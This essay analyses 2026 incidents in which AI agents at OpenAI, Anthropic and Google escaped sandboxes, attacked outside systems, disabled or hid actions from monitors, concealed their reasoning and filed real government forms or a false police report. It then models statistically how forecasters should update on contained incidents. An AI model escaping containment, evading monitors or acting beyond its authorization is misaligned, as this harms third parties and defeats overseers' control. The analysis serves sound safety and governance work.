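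OpenAI resumed training under tighter controls. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), these controls added an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of training. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted smaller runs in August but held back its largest planned run. The company restarted that run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

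Anthropic also temporarily halted some reinforcement learning in August because agents in its test environments had acted on the internet without authorization, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic wrote in a post on August 31 that it had also halted external evaluations of its models' hacking ability.

OpenAI's next pause was broader, covering both the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It began after a model in training got around its network restrictions on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) points out that OpenAI's incident report gave this escape as the reason. Some reports connected the pause to unexpected behavior by OpenAI's agents on US government websites, because the company had disclosed that behavior only hours before announcing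 the pause. Training resumed on October 1 without internet access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

In late September OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Holding back a finished product is stronger evidence of caution than pausing training, because a competitor can win customers in the meantime.

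The last and longest delay was Anthropic's. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research runs continued. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if its security was still unsatisfactory in January.

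### Whether the pauses were long enough

What OpenAI required before ending its September pause matters more than the pause's length of 11 days. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before it resumed training, whereas NASA did much less between the foam strike of October 2002 and Columbia's launch.

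But OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were good enough. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found more vulnerabilities during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two groups had not verified this. Agents also disabled monitoring tools at OpenAI in early October, days after training resumed.

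New incidents after a repair show that the repair was incomplete, but they show complacency only if the company was more confident in the repair than it had reason to be. After the NORAD alarm of 1979, Harold Brown told President Carter that such an incident could not happen again. OpenAI was more careful, saying that it expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

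OpenAI's summary of its break-out tests was closer to Brown's. The company took some comfort from finding no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity." That finding doesn't rule out routes that take effort, and the agents at Hugging Face had put in a great deal of effort.

Anthropic's plans also show how far competition limits voluntary caution. Amodei said the company would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He evidently thinks the right wait is at least four times as long as the one his company will adopt on its own. He called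 even six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Did the incidents cause the caution?

The emergency stops in July and September followed particular incidents within hours or days, so the connection is clear, but it is less clear for the larger changes. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," though the attack had made them more urgent. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the November delay.

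Amodei was worried before July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), published on June 10, describes his call for mandatory testing of models for several dangers, including loss of control. The essay it reports on, his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued that political institutions move far too slowly for a technology that in four years had come to write most of the code at AI companies. The incidents may have made leaders readier to do something that some of them already wanted, much as the Cuban missile crisis did with the test ban.

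Growing capabilities could explain the caution just as well. A company that expects its next model to be much more powerful has reason to improve its security even if the last one never escaped. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* quotes the commentator Andrew Curran, who thought attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories had begun to shift in June. He attributed the shift to more persistent models and to what staff saw in internal tests. This is one person's impression, but it places the shift before the attack.

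Neither company is a neutral source on its own motives. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on November 19, less than two weeks before Amodei's announcement, and investors would rather hear that the company chose a delay than that an accident forced one. Critics have also long suspected Anthropic of using frightening predictions as marketing, or of seeking strict rules to protect its lead. But marketing would hardly require the company to reassign more than a hundred people and postpone its next model.

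### What governments required

The US government first responded by refusing to slow down. In mid-September, two days after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to go slower, Donald Trump answered that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explains that Trump sees AI as a contest with China, and that his allies call the safety concerns overblown or self-serving.

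This isn't necessarily complacency, since a president could take the danger seriously and still think that losing to China would be worse. Trump does appear to consider the danger small, but he favored light regulation well before July, and the incidents seem to have left his opinion unchanged rather than reassured him.

In September Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers. Like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, the agreement could help two rivals manage an emergency, but it doesn't restrict what either of them builds. On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a nonbinding accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a promise to "self-police."

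The government became stricter in October, after Anthropic disclosed several things its models had done during testing. One model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but when the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department in May and August. Another model reported an invented murder to the Philadelphia police, and TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* reports that Anthropic waited more than two months to tell them. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned it would not tolerate delay.

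A week later, on October 16, three federal agencies published ten practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their controls. They also advise companies to check that their monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, which suggests that this is good advice. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should preserve the model and its environment so that investigators can study them.

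The agencies also defined two terms, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out. A control incident occurs when agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on them. A control near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. By these definitions, the attack on Hugging Face was an incident rather than a near miss, even if it ended luckily. The events that the government counts as near misses will therefore mostly be minor, like many of those in the airlines' reports. Reports of them could still help outsiders estimate how often a small failure becomes a large one if companies submit them, but the whole document is voluntary.

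Officials were still designing the reporting process in mid-October, although the demand for immediate disclosure sounds mandatory. As late as November 30, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report. One binding law, New York's rules for the largest developers, takes effect in January 2027, but the state finalized it before the summer's incidents.

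Courts and legislatures had settled nothing by December. California's lawsuit against OpenAI was a few weeks old. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it can't have been a response to the attack. In Congress, large Democratic gains in the November elections made safety legislation more likely. Amodei wants a law that requires risk assessments and lets the government halt a model that is too dangerous. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act.

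### Are AI companies normalizing deviance?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting toward failure in the way NASA did. They compare Challenger with Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and draw four mechanisms from research on such disasters. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success creates false assurance. The structure of a large organization keeps safety information from the people who need it. Outside oversight weakens as regulators come to trust the companies they regulate. They think all four are now at work in AI companies.

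The companies themselves complain of production pressure. OpenAI said that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost," according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The company paused anyway, so the pressure did not always prevent a pause.

The July attack is good evidence of poor internal communication, since the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp what some staff had already seen. A better reporting system might be enough to help uninformed leaders, but overconfident ones would need a different remedy.

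Barkett and colleagues consider weakened oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four mechanisms. Boeing's employees carried out much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, and AI companies similarly write, test and enforce their own safety policies. The comparison fairly describes the reliance on companies to oversee themselves. But there was little oversight of AI companies to weaken, and it grew slightly in 2026 through the October guidance and the visits by METR and Redwood.

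False assurance is the mechanism that matters most for complacency, but it has the least evidence. Barkett and colleagues argue that companies treat good test results and uneventful releases as proof of safety, which makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next model. This is plausible, but they don't identify a decision in which a manager approved something because the last release had gone well, whereas NASA's waivers contain that reasoning in writing. They do cite the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI responded to it by stopping work.

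They concede that they have no "smoking gun" and that the same evidence would fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. They chose their historical cases for the thoroughness of the records, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Their argument is therefore mostly an analogy, though they have real evidence of production pressure and poor communication.

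They also propose a test. If companies are learning, their safety policies should change in response to new information about safety, and the standards should become clearer or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, the policies should loosen in response to competition. The record so far is mixed. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which looks like normalization. Nine months later the company delayed its next model although no policy or law required it to, which looks like learning.

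OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, is harder to classify. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August, when its models were approaching or reaching the most serious danger levels the framework describes. A responsible company would revise an old document at that point. But NASA also revised its limit on O-ring erosion when the damage approached that limit, and the revision made the next launch possible. We can tell whether OpenAI's revision is responsible or resembles NASA's only by comparing the old standard with the new one.

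The same problem affects OpenAI's latest proposal. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30 by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. The limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. A threshold that a company must justify crossing is still an obstacle, so Downes (2026) is too harsh in calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But if "confidence" comes to mean that nothing has gone badly wrong so far, the limits will rise in the way Diane Vaughan described at NASA.

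It therefore matters who judges the safeguards. Barkett and colleagues want each stage of a release to require positive evidence of safety, and they want someone outside the management chain responsible for shipping the product to have the power to halt it. Under the federal guidance, a company's senior leaders decide whether to restart. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could report what they saw, which would have helped in June, but access alone would not let them stop a training run.

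### Whether people heed a warning

Some people hope that a frightening but limited AI incident will lead society to take the larger danger seriously. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) offers evidence for a modest version of this view. Hoefer thinks the government's response to the visa applications may matter more than the applications themselves, because a shared record of incidents would make later harms easier to deal with.

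The visa incident did no harm, since the State Department processed none of the applications, and the experiments suggest that people find harmless near misses reassuring. Yet officials demanded disclosure within days, while the far more serious attack in July had led to no comparable order. This may be partly because the incident affected the government this time. Officials may also have been reacting to the whole series of incidents by October, or their new task force may have been looking for work.

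Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superintelligence would kill everyone, expected much less. In *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 to accompany their book on the subject, they argue that an AI capable of taking over would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any warning would therefore have to come from a weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

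They also predict that people will get used to escape attempts, because each will be only slightly more competent than the last and so won't seem like news. They point out that the world did not ban the riskiest virus research after COVID, though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak as its cause. They describe the response to AI warnings up to 2025 as "a collective shrug."

Two leading companies responded in 2026 by halting work, and their chief executives asked for legislation. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that nobody stopped building more powerful systems, and that Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable. But that standard counts any response short of a ban as a failure. Contained incidents also cannot test their main claim, because it concerns a system that would prevent people from containing it.

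Part of their argument fits the year's events well. They contrast AI companies with NASA's engineers, who traced the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967 to a few probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. OpenAI could say roughly how training had taught its agents to cheat, but it couldn't satisfactorily explain why agents interfered with their monitors in October. Most of the fixes it described were to the barriers around the models. But understanding a problem doesn't guarantee caution. NASA's managers launched Challenger on a freezing morning even though its engineers had understood by 1985 that cold made the O-rings slow to seal.

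The response may also have been too narrow. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, consider a different event that summer more worrying. In June, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available AI models could drive a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Anyone can run such models on their own machines, so stricter training rules at OpenAI and Anthropic would not affect them.

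People who think the alarm is excessive can point out that many incidents look smaller on inspection. A headline about rogue AI may turn out to describe an agent that copied public data to the wrong place. In September the Department of Education found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases, and the Securities and Exchange Commission said agents had accessed no private information.

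But inspection made other incidents look larger, as when OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Inspection has also kept adding to the number of known incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins only by reviewing 141,000 test runs. In September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. Someone who examines one incident closely may reasonably become less worried about it and still conclude that agents get out of control more often than anyone knew in June.

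Late disclosure isn't good evidence of complacency either. A company may stay silent because it thinks an incident is trivial, or because it fears the consequences of admitting to it. Only the first is complacency, but both keep other companies from learning from the incident, as the airlines' silence did before the crash of TWA 514.

### Whether opinion and forecasts moved

Some of the clearest alarm came from inside the companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. According to unwire.hk's summary of the report, *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), some models left out parts of their reasoning or gave explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them but did not reflect how they had reached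 their answers. Some researchers wanted to stop training new models, while others thought they could solve the problems.

This resembles Morton Thiokol, where the engineers who handled the damaged seals were the most worried. But the sources were anonymous, and a reporter who looks for frightened employees will hear less from the calm ones. Lotz mentions another group at Anthropic that expects humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected that idea and disputed the reporting about it.

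Anthropic's admission that its models had broken into three organizations did not deter investors. Four months later, in November, the company raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares fell below the offering price in early trading on the day Mills's article appeared, then rose by more than 10% on the day Amodei announced the delay. But Anthropic also had news about encryption that day, so we can't attribute the rise to the delay. Share prices are also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because investors can't profit from correctly predicting the end of the world.

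The November elections are equally hard to interpret. The Business Times links the better prospects for safety legislation to growing public concern as well as to the Democrats' victories, but people vote on many issues, and their worries about AI included jobs as well as security. Isolating the effect of the July attack would require a poll that asked the same people the same question about catastrophic risk shortly before and after it.

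Changes in the best-known AI forecasts also would not show whether contained incidents cause complacency. These forecasts are mostly about when AI will match human abilities, and a new model could lead a forecaster to expect that sooner without making them more worried about losing control of AI.

An earlier exercise gives a better idea of how much an incident should change a skeptic's mind. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and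 avoid being shut down.

The participants' answers implied that, on average, such a question would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point. This average includes the possibility that evaluators find nothing, so a positive finding could move a skeptic much further. The July attack falls short of that finding because, although the agents stole credentials and got around their controls, the published accounts don't describe them copying themselves elsewhere to survive a shutdown. A skeptic from 2024 whose estimate barely moved in July 2026 may therefore have been consistent rather than complacent. But someone who had put the risk at 0.12% partly because such an attack seemed far-fetched would have had good reason to raise that estimate.

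## How a forecaster should update on contained incidents

July's attack gave skeptics a reason to raise their estimates of catastrophic risk, but it also ended without a catastrophe, which is a reason to lower them. Any contained incident gives a forecaster both kinds of evidence. The net effect depends on whether the forecaster knew less beforehand about how likely such incidents are or about how likely they are to end in disaster.

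The expected number of catastrophes a year is the incident rate multiplied by the probability that an incident escalates. If there are five incidents a year and one in fifty escalates, we should expect a catastrophe about once a decade. Another contained incident raises the estimate of the incident rate and lowers the estimate of the escalation probability.

### Two forecasters and six incidents

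A forecaster can work out the net effect with a standard statistical model. The model assumes that incidents arrive at a steady average rate, that each has the same chance of escalating, and that her beliefs about these two quantities are independent. She starts with a prior for each quantity, which is what she believes before the new evidence arrives. For the incident rate, she expresses her rough estimate as if she had already seen *a* incidents in *b* years. This is a Gamma(*a*, *b*) prior, with an average of *a*/*b*. For the escalation probability, she does so as if she had already seen *α* incidents escalate and *β* end safely. This is a Beta(*α*, *β*) prior, with an average of *α*/(*α* + *β*).

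Updating is then a matter of adding to the counts. If n contained incidents happen in t years, her expected catastrophe rate becomes

(a + n)/(b + t) × α/(α + β + n)

Each incident adds one to the numerator of the first fraction and one to the denominator of the second. Adding one to a smaller number changes it by a larger proportion, so over a fixed period, each further incident raises the expected catastrophe rate if α + β is greater than a, lowers it if α + β is less than a, and leaves it unchanged if they are equal.

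Suppose two forecasters follow the same AI lab for a year and see six contained incidents. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk from AI.

The outsider knows little about how often agents escape. He expects one incident a year, but would easily change his mind (a = 1, b = 1). He is more confident about escalation. Based on an industry he considers similar, he thinks about one incident in ten becomes a catastrophe (α = 1, β = 9).

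The insider has watched agents get around their limits 20 times in four years, so she is fairly sure the rate is about five a year (a = 20, b = 4). Her guess at the chance of escalation is also one in ten, but she has very little confidence in it (α = 0.2, β = 1.8) because all 20 incidents happened in sealed tests, where nothing could have escalated.

| Contained incidents in the year | Outsider's expected catastrophes per year | Insider's expected catastrophes per year |
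|---|---|---|
| Before the year begins | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| One | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Three | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Six | 0.22 | 0.13 |

After six incidents, the outsider's estimate of the incident rate rises from 1 a year to 3.5, while his estimate of the escalation probability falls only from 10% to about 6%, so his expected catastrophe rate more than doubles. The insider had expected about five incidents, so her estimate of the incident rate barely changes, from 5 to 5.2. But she had seen almost no outcomes before, so the six safe ones lower her estimate of the escalation probability from 10% to 2.5%.

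Both of them reasoned correctly from the same six events, but one became more worried and the other less, like Sandman's safety officer and tank crew. We can also use the model to judge complacency, because it gives the amount of reassurance the evidence warrants. The outsider would be complacent if he adopted the insider's 2.5%. His expected catastrophe rate would then be about 0.09, slightly lower than before the year began, even though his own evidence called for more alarm.

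Like the outsider, most people outside the AI companies in July 2026 had no idea that agents were escaping so often. But they also had little reason to hold a firm view of the escalation probability, because no industry has a record of escalating AI incidents. For someone equally unsure about the incident rate and the escalation probability, further incidents should have made little difference to the expected catastrophe rate.

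### How little six escapes prove

The drop in the insider's estimate to 2.5% depends a good deal on her prior. Even without a prior, the six escapes limit how high the escalation probability could plausibly be. If it were 39%, the chance of all six ending safely would be 0.61^6, or about 5%. By the usual convention, 39% is therefore the 95% upper bound, because any higher probability would make six safe endings even less likely.

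Six escapes count against extreme pessimism. If half of all such incidents ended in catastrophe, the chance of six escapes in a row would be less than 2%. But bringing the upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per incident below 10% would take 29 escapes without a catastrophe, and bringing it below 1% would take 299. Even the Space Shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger gave an upper bound of about 12% per flight.

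### When the assumptions fail

The model treats the frequency of incidents and their chance of escalating as separate, though the two may be connected. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares damaging AI incidents to fires, which can start small and spread quickly when someone is careless. In a dry summer, fires are both more common and more likely to spread. Weak containment could likewise make AI incidents more common and more likely to escalate.

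Suppose a forecaster considers two situations equally likely. With strong containment, there is on average one incident a year, with a 1% chance of escalating. With weak containment, there are on average six a year, each with a 5% chance. After a year with six contained incidents, she should be more than 99% sure that containment is weak, because strong containment would hardly ever result in six incidents in a year. Her average estimate of the escalation probability rises from 3% to 5%, even though all six ended safely. This seriously undermines the idea that each contained incident must be at least a little reassuring about the next one.

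AI systems also become more capable each year, so an escape by last year's agents is weaker evidence about next year's. The simplest correction is to give old escapes less weight. If each counts as half a safe ending, the outsider's expected catastrophe rate after six incidents is 0.27 instead of 0.22, and the insider's is 0.21 instead of 0.13. If the next system is so different that the earlier escapes are no evidence of how its incidents would end, the figures are 0.35 and 0.52, and both forecasters finish the year more worried than they started. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably choose something close to this last correction. The model doesn't determine how large the discount should be, and most of the disagreement about AI incidents is probably about that.

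Several incidents may share a cause, as OpenAI's did when agents used the same package store in May, June and July. Suppose the six incidents came from only two flaws, and the forecasters count flaws instead of incidents. The outsider's expected rate is then about 0.13 and the insider's 0.22, each close to the other's earlier estimate, because the outsider has less reason for alarm and the insider has only two tests of escalation for reassurance. Counting flaws overcorrects a little, since each incident was still a separate chance for something to go badly wrong, so the right count is between two and six.

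Safeguards may improve after each event. If a repair halves the incident rate, the outsider's 0.22 becomes 0.11, almost exactly where he began. But the repair may not work, and if he gives it an even chance, his estimate is 0.16. An uneventful restart is only weak evidence that the repair worked. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that a company should reproduce the original failure, if it can do so safely, and show that the new controls withstand a comparable challenge. According to National Law Review, the federal guidance of October 2026 similarly recommends replaying the agent's actions to check that the strengthened controls would have caught them.

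Growth in the number of agents can raise the total danger even if the danger per agent falls. Suppose the laboratory ran six times as many agents this year as in the year the outsider had in mind, so he should have expected exactly six incidents. After all six ended safely, he would lower his expected yearly rate of catastrophe for the original number of agents from 0.10 to 0.0625. But the laboratory now runs six times that many, so his expected rate for the coming year is 0.375. A company could truthfully report that its agents had become safer even though the total danger was almost four times his first estimate.

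Counting incidents per run solves this only if the runs are comparable. Eurasia Review reports that the UK AI Security Institute gave agents a hacking challenge in July 2026 and found unauthorized activity on real systems in 10 of 122 runs, about 1 in 12. Anthropic's review found three break-ins in about 141,000 runs, or 1 in 47,000. The institute had left the internet open and disabled some safeguards to see what the agents could do, and it also counted behavior milder than break-ins. Neither figure would be a sensible estimate for agents in ordinary use.

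Finally, the number of known incidents depends on what companies disclose and what journalists cover. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security firm counts roughly 30 accounts that four companies disclosed between July and October. The article estimates from laboratory reports and other documented cases that the true number is probably over 80. Hoffmann (2025) warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database overrepresents whatever attracts attention because it relies on journalism.

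Fuller disclosure can raise the incident count even when behavior hasn't changed, as with the airlines' reports. It should also lower a forecaster's estimate of the probability that an incident escalates, because more incidents are now known and still none has become a catastrophe. If the six known incidents turned out to be six of sixteen, the outsider's expected rate would rise to 0.33 and the insider's would fall to 0.08, each moving further in the direction it was already going. Any count for the most recent quarter is almost certainly too low, because incidents can take months to detect or confirm. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the false tip one of its models had sent to the Philadelphia police, and Google took about four months to confirm its May break-ins.

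### Scoring how much protection was left

The analysis so far counts every contained incident equally, whether the first of five barriers stopped it or the last. Nuclear engineers have a better method, precursor analysis. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor program, which began in 1979, analysts take a real event at a plant and calculate the probability that it would have led to reactor core damage.

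Analysts treat whatever failed as failed and assign whatever worked its ordinary chance of failing. Suppose a pump breaks down, and core damage would then require a backup pump to fail, which happens 1 time in 50, and an operator to miss the problem, which happens 1 time in 10. The event scores 1 in 500. If the backup pump had been out for repair, the same breakdown would score 1 in 10, even though the operator caught the problem and the outcome was the same. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an event as a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least 1 in 1,000. Because analysts give no extra credit for a good outcome, the method guards against treating a near miss as evidence of resilience.

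On September 24, 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, and the reactor began losing cooling water. The operators cut back the emergency cooling because their gauge misleadingly showed the water level rising. After about 20 minutes they worked out what was wrong and closed a second valve, and the core was undamaged.

At Three Mile Island in March 1979, the operators of a reactor from the same manufacturer made the same mistake, but took more than two hours to close the second valve. Three Mile Island's core also had far more heat to remove, because the reactor had been running close to full power, while Davis-Besse had been at only 9%.

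In 1978, a precursor analyst looking at the 1977 Davis-Besse incident would have asked what the same mistake would do at full power with a slower crew, and the answer was roughly Three Mile Island. Someone who only counted outcomes would have missed this, because the incident ended safely. The commission's analysts later ranked it among the most serious precursors in American nuclear power history.

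Scores also improve the estimate of the catastrophe rate. A forecaster can add up a year's scores instead of multiplying the number of incidents by one average escalation probability. If five incidents score 0.1% each and a sixth scores 10%, the total is 0.105 expected catastrophes, nearly all of it from the sixth. A laboratory that reviewed all six equally would spend most of its effort on the five that add little to the total.

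Such precise scores would be hard to produce for AI. Nuclear analysts have an agreed end point, core damage, and decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. AI researchers disagree about which paths lead to catastrophe, and nobody has comparable failure rates for sandboxes or monitors. The barriers are also unlikely to fail independently. In the pump example, if whatever makes the backup pump fail also makes the operator fail half the time, the score rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 100. An AI agent, unlike a pump, may also try to deceive its operator. Agents at OpenAI have disabled the tools for monitoring them, and an agent that can do that may get past several barriers at once.

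A forecaster can still roughly rank incidents by how much protection was left. On September 20, OpenAI's engineers could still stop the run by hand after the automatic stop failed. In July, none of OpenAI's own barriers stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Much less protection was left in July, so a forecaster should give that incident far more weight.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

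A record of escapes might also mislead because nobody would be left to add a catastrophe that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate such dangers from the past will therefore underestimate them.

In one example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Half of all possible histories have no eruption, and another 5% have an eruption with survivors. Among the histories that still contain people, only 5 in 55, or about 9%, include an eruption. A forecaster who took 9% as the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero.

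Ćirković and colleagues also describe a series of possible disasters, each with some chance of happening and some chance of being lethal. These chances correspond to an incident rate and an escalation probability. In that version, survivors do learn something from their escapes, because surviving many disasters makes it unlikely that each was very lethal. Someone who began with no opinion and had survived two disasters would put the chance that the next is lethal at 1 in 4, on average. Survival therefore lowers the estimated escalation probability in their model, just as it does with the Beta prior.

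Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that the historical record is biased in this way. A simple calculation seems to support him. Suppose the chance of an eruption was either 50% or 5%, we don't know which, and we find no trace of one. The chance of finding no trace was 50% in the first case and 95% in the second, so the finding favors the lower risk by 1.9 to 1. The ratio is the same whether or not an eruption would have killed everyone. A critic could reply that we were bound to find ourselves alive, so our survival shouldn't count as evidence. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* tries to avoid the dispute by deriving a limit on the frequency of cosmic catastrophes that doesn't depend on our having survived.

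The dispute matters little for most of the incidents here, because plenty of people survived to study 1914, Challenger and Three Mile Island, and plenty would survive most AI disasters. It matters when escalation would mean extinction or something close to it. Whichever side is right, it would be unwise to rely only on the record of escapes in those cases, because six or even sixty escapes still leave a risk that nobody should accept.

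### What a laboratory can do

To estimate how likely its incidents are to escalate, a laboratory should record what stopped each one. Eurasia Review proposes a short standard record: the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond that assignment, how people detected and contained it, whether it affected anyone else, and the conditions for resuming. The record should also separate what the agent did from guesses about what it intended. Independent Australia's *AI near misses* proposes recording who noticed, who acted and whether the fix worked.

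These details help a forecaster avoid mistaking luck for protection. Suppose a laboratory has had six incidents. Its safeguards stopped two, and the other four ended because the agents stopped on their own. Someone with no prior opinion who counted all six as successes for the safeguards would estimate that they work about 88% of the time. Counting only those two as successes gives about 38%.

The record should also include what the barriers blocked, or the safeguards will look worse than they are. National Law Review notes that the federal guidance recommends keeping records of actions that an agent attempted and the system refused. The guidance also recommends that investigators check whether similar agents were involved or had the same control failure, which would help a forecaster decide whether to count six incidents as six separate failures or only two.

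The guidance also recommends documenting the decision to restart and the risk that remains. We know how NASA's tolerance for damaged O-rings grew because of its waivers. A laboratory that kept similar records could compare its latest decision with one from a year earlier and notice the drift before an accident. It would have to make that comparison, since NASA's tolerance grew even though it had the waivers.

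The laboratory should also decide in advance which events will stop its work. If the experiments on near misses are right, the hours after a harmless incident are a bad time to set a standard, because the people setting it have just been reassured. With a rule in place, OpenAI's staff would not have had to judge for themselves on June 27 whether to stop the run. The Vanguard USA reports that the guidance calls for shutdown policies that cover control failures, monitor outages and tampering with monitors. A laboratory could add its own triggers. For example, after a second incident with the same cause, it could halt every similar agent until someone outside the team had checked the repair.

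Triggers that are too sensitive will stop work for trivial reasons, and staff will get used to overriding them. Even a well-chosen trigger does nothing if the managers who set it can also waive it. Lawrence Mulloy imposed a constraint on Shuttle launches and then waived it for six flights. The rule should name who can grant an exception, preferably someone who is not responsible for the schedule, and require that every exception be recorded.

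Finally, laboratories should report near misses to people outside the company. No single laboratory will collect 299 comparable escapes soon, but several together might learn something useful about escalation. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine industries and found that near misses greatly outnumber harmful events. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. Wei and Heim also found a consensus that organizations should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

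Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because fear of penalties discourages reports. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own admissions about its agents, and other companies may conclude that candor is dangerous, even if the state has a good case. But excusing companies from responsibility also has drawbacks. Wei and Heim cite research finding that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The usual answer is two systems, with mandatory reports of serious harm going to a regulator and voluntary reports of near misses going to a body that can't punish anyone.

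Aviation does this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect the confidential reports. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) could do the same for AI. It doesn't regulate AI companies either, and the October guidance already names it as one of the agencies to receive voluntary reports. NIST also plans to study what such reports need to contain, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

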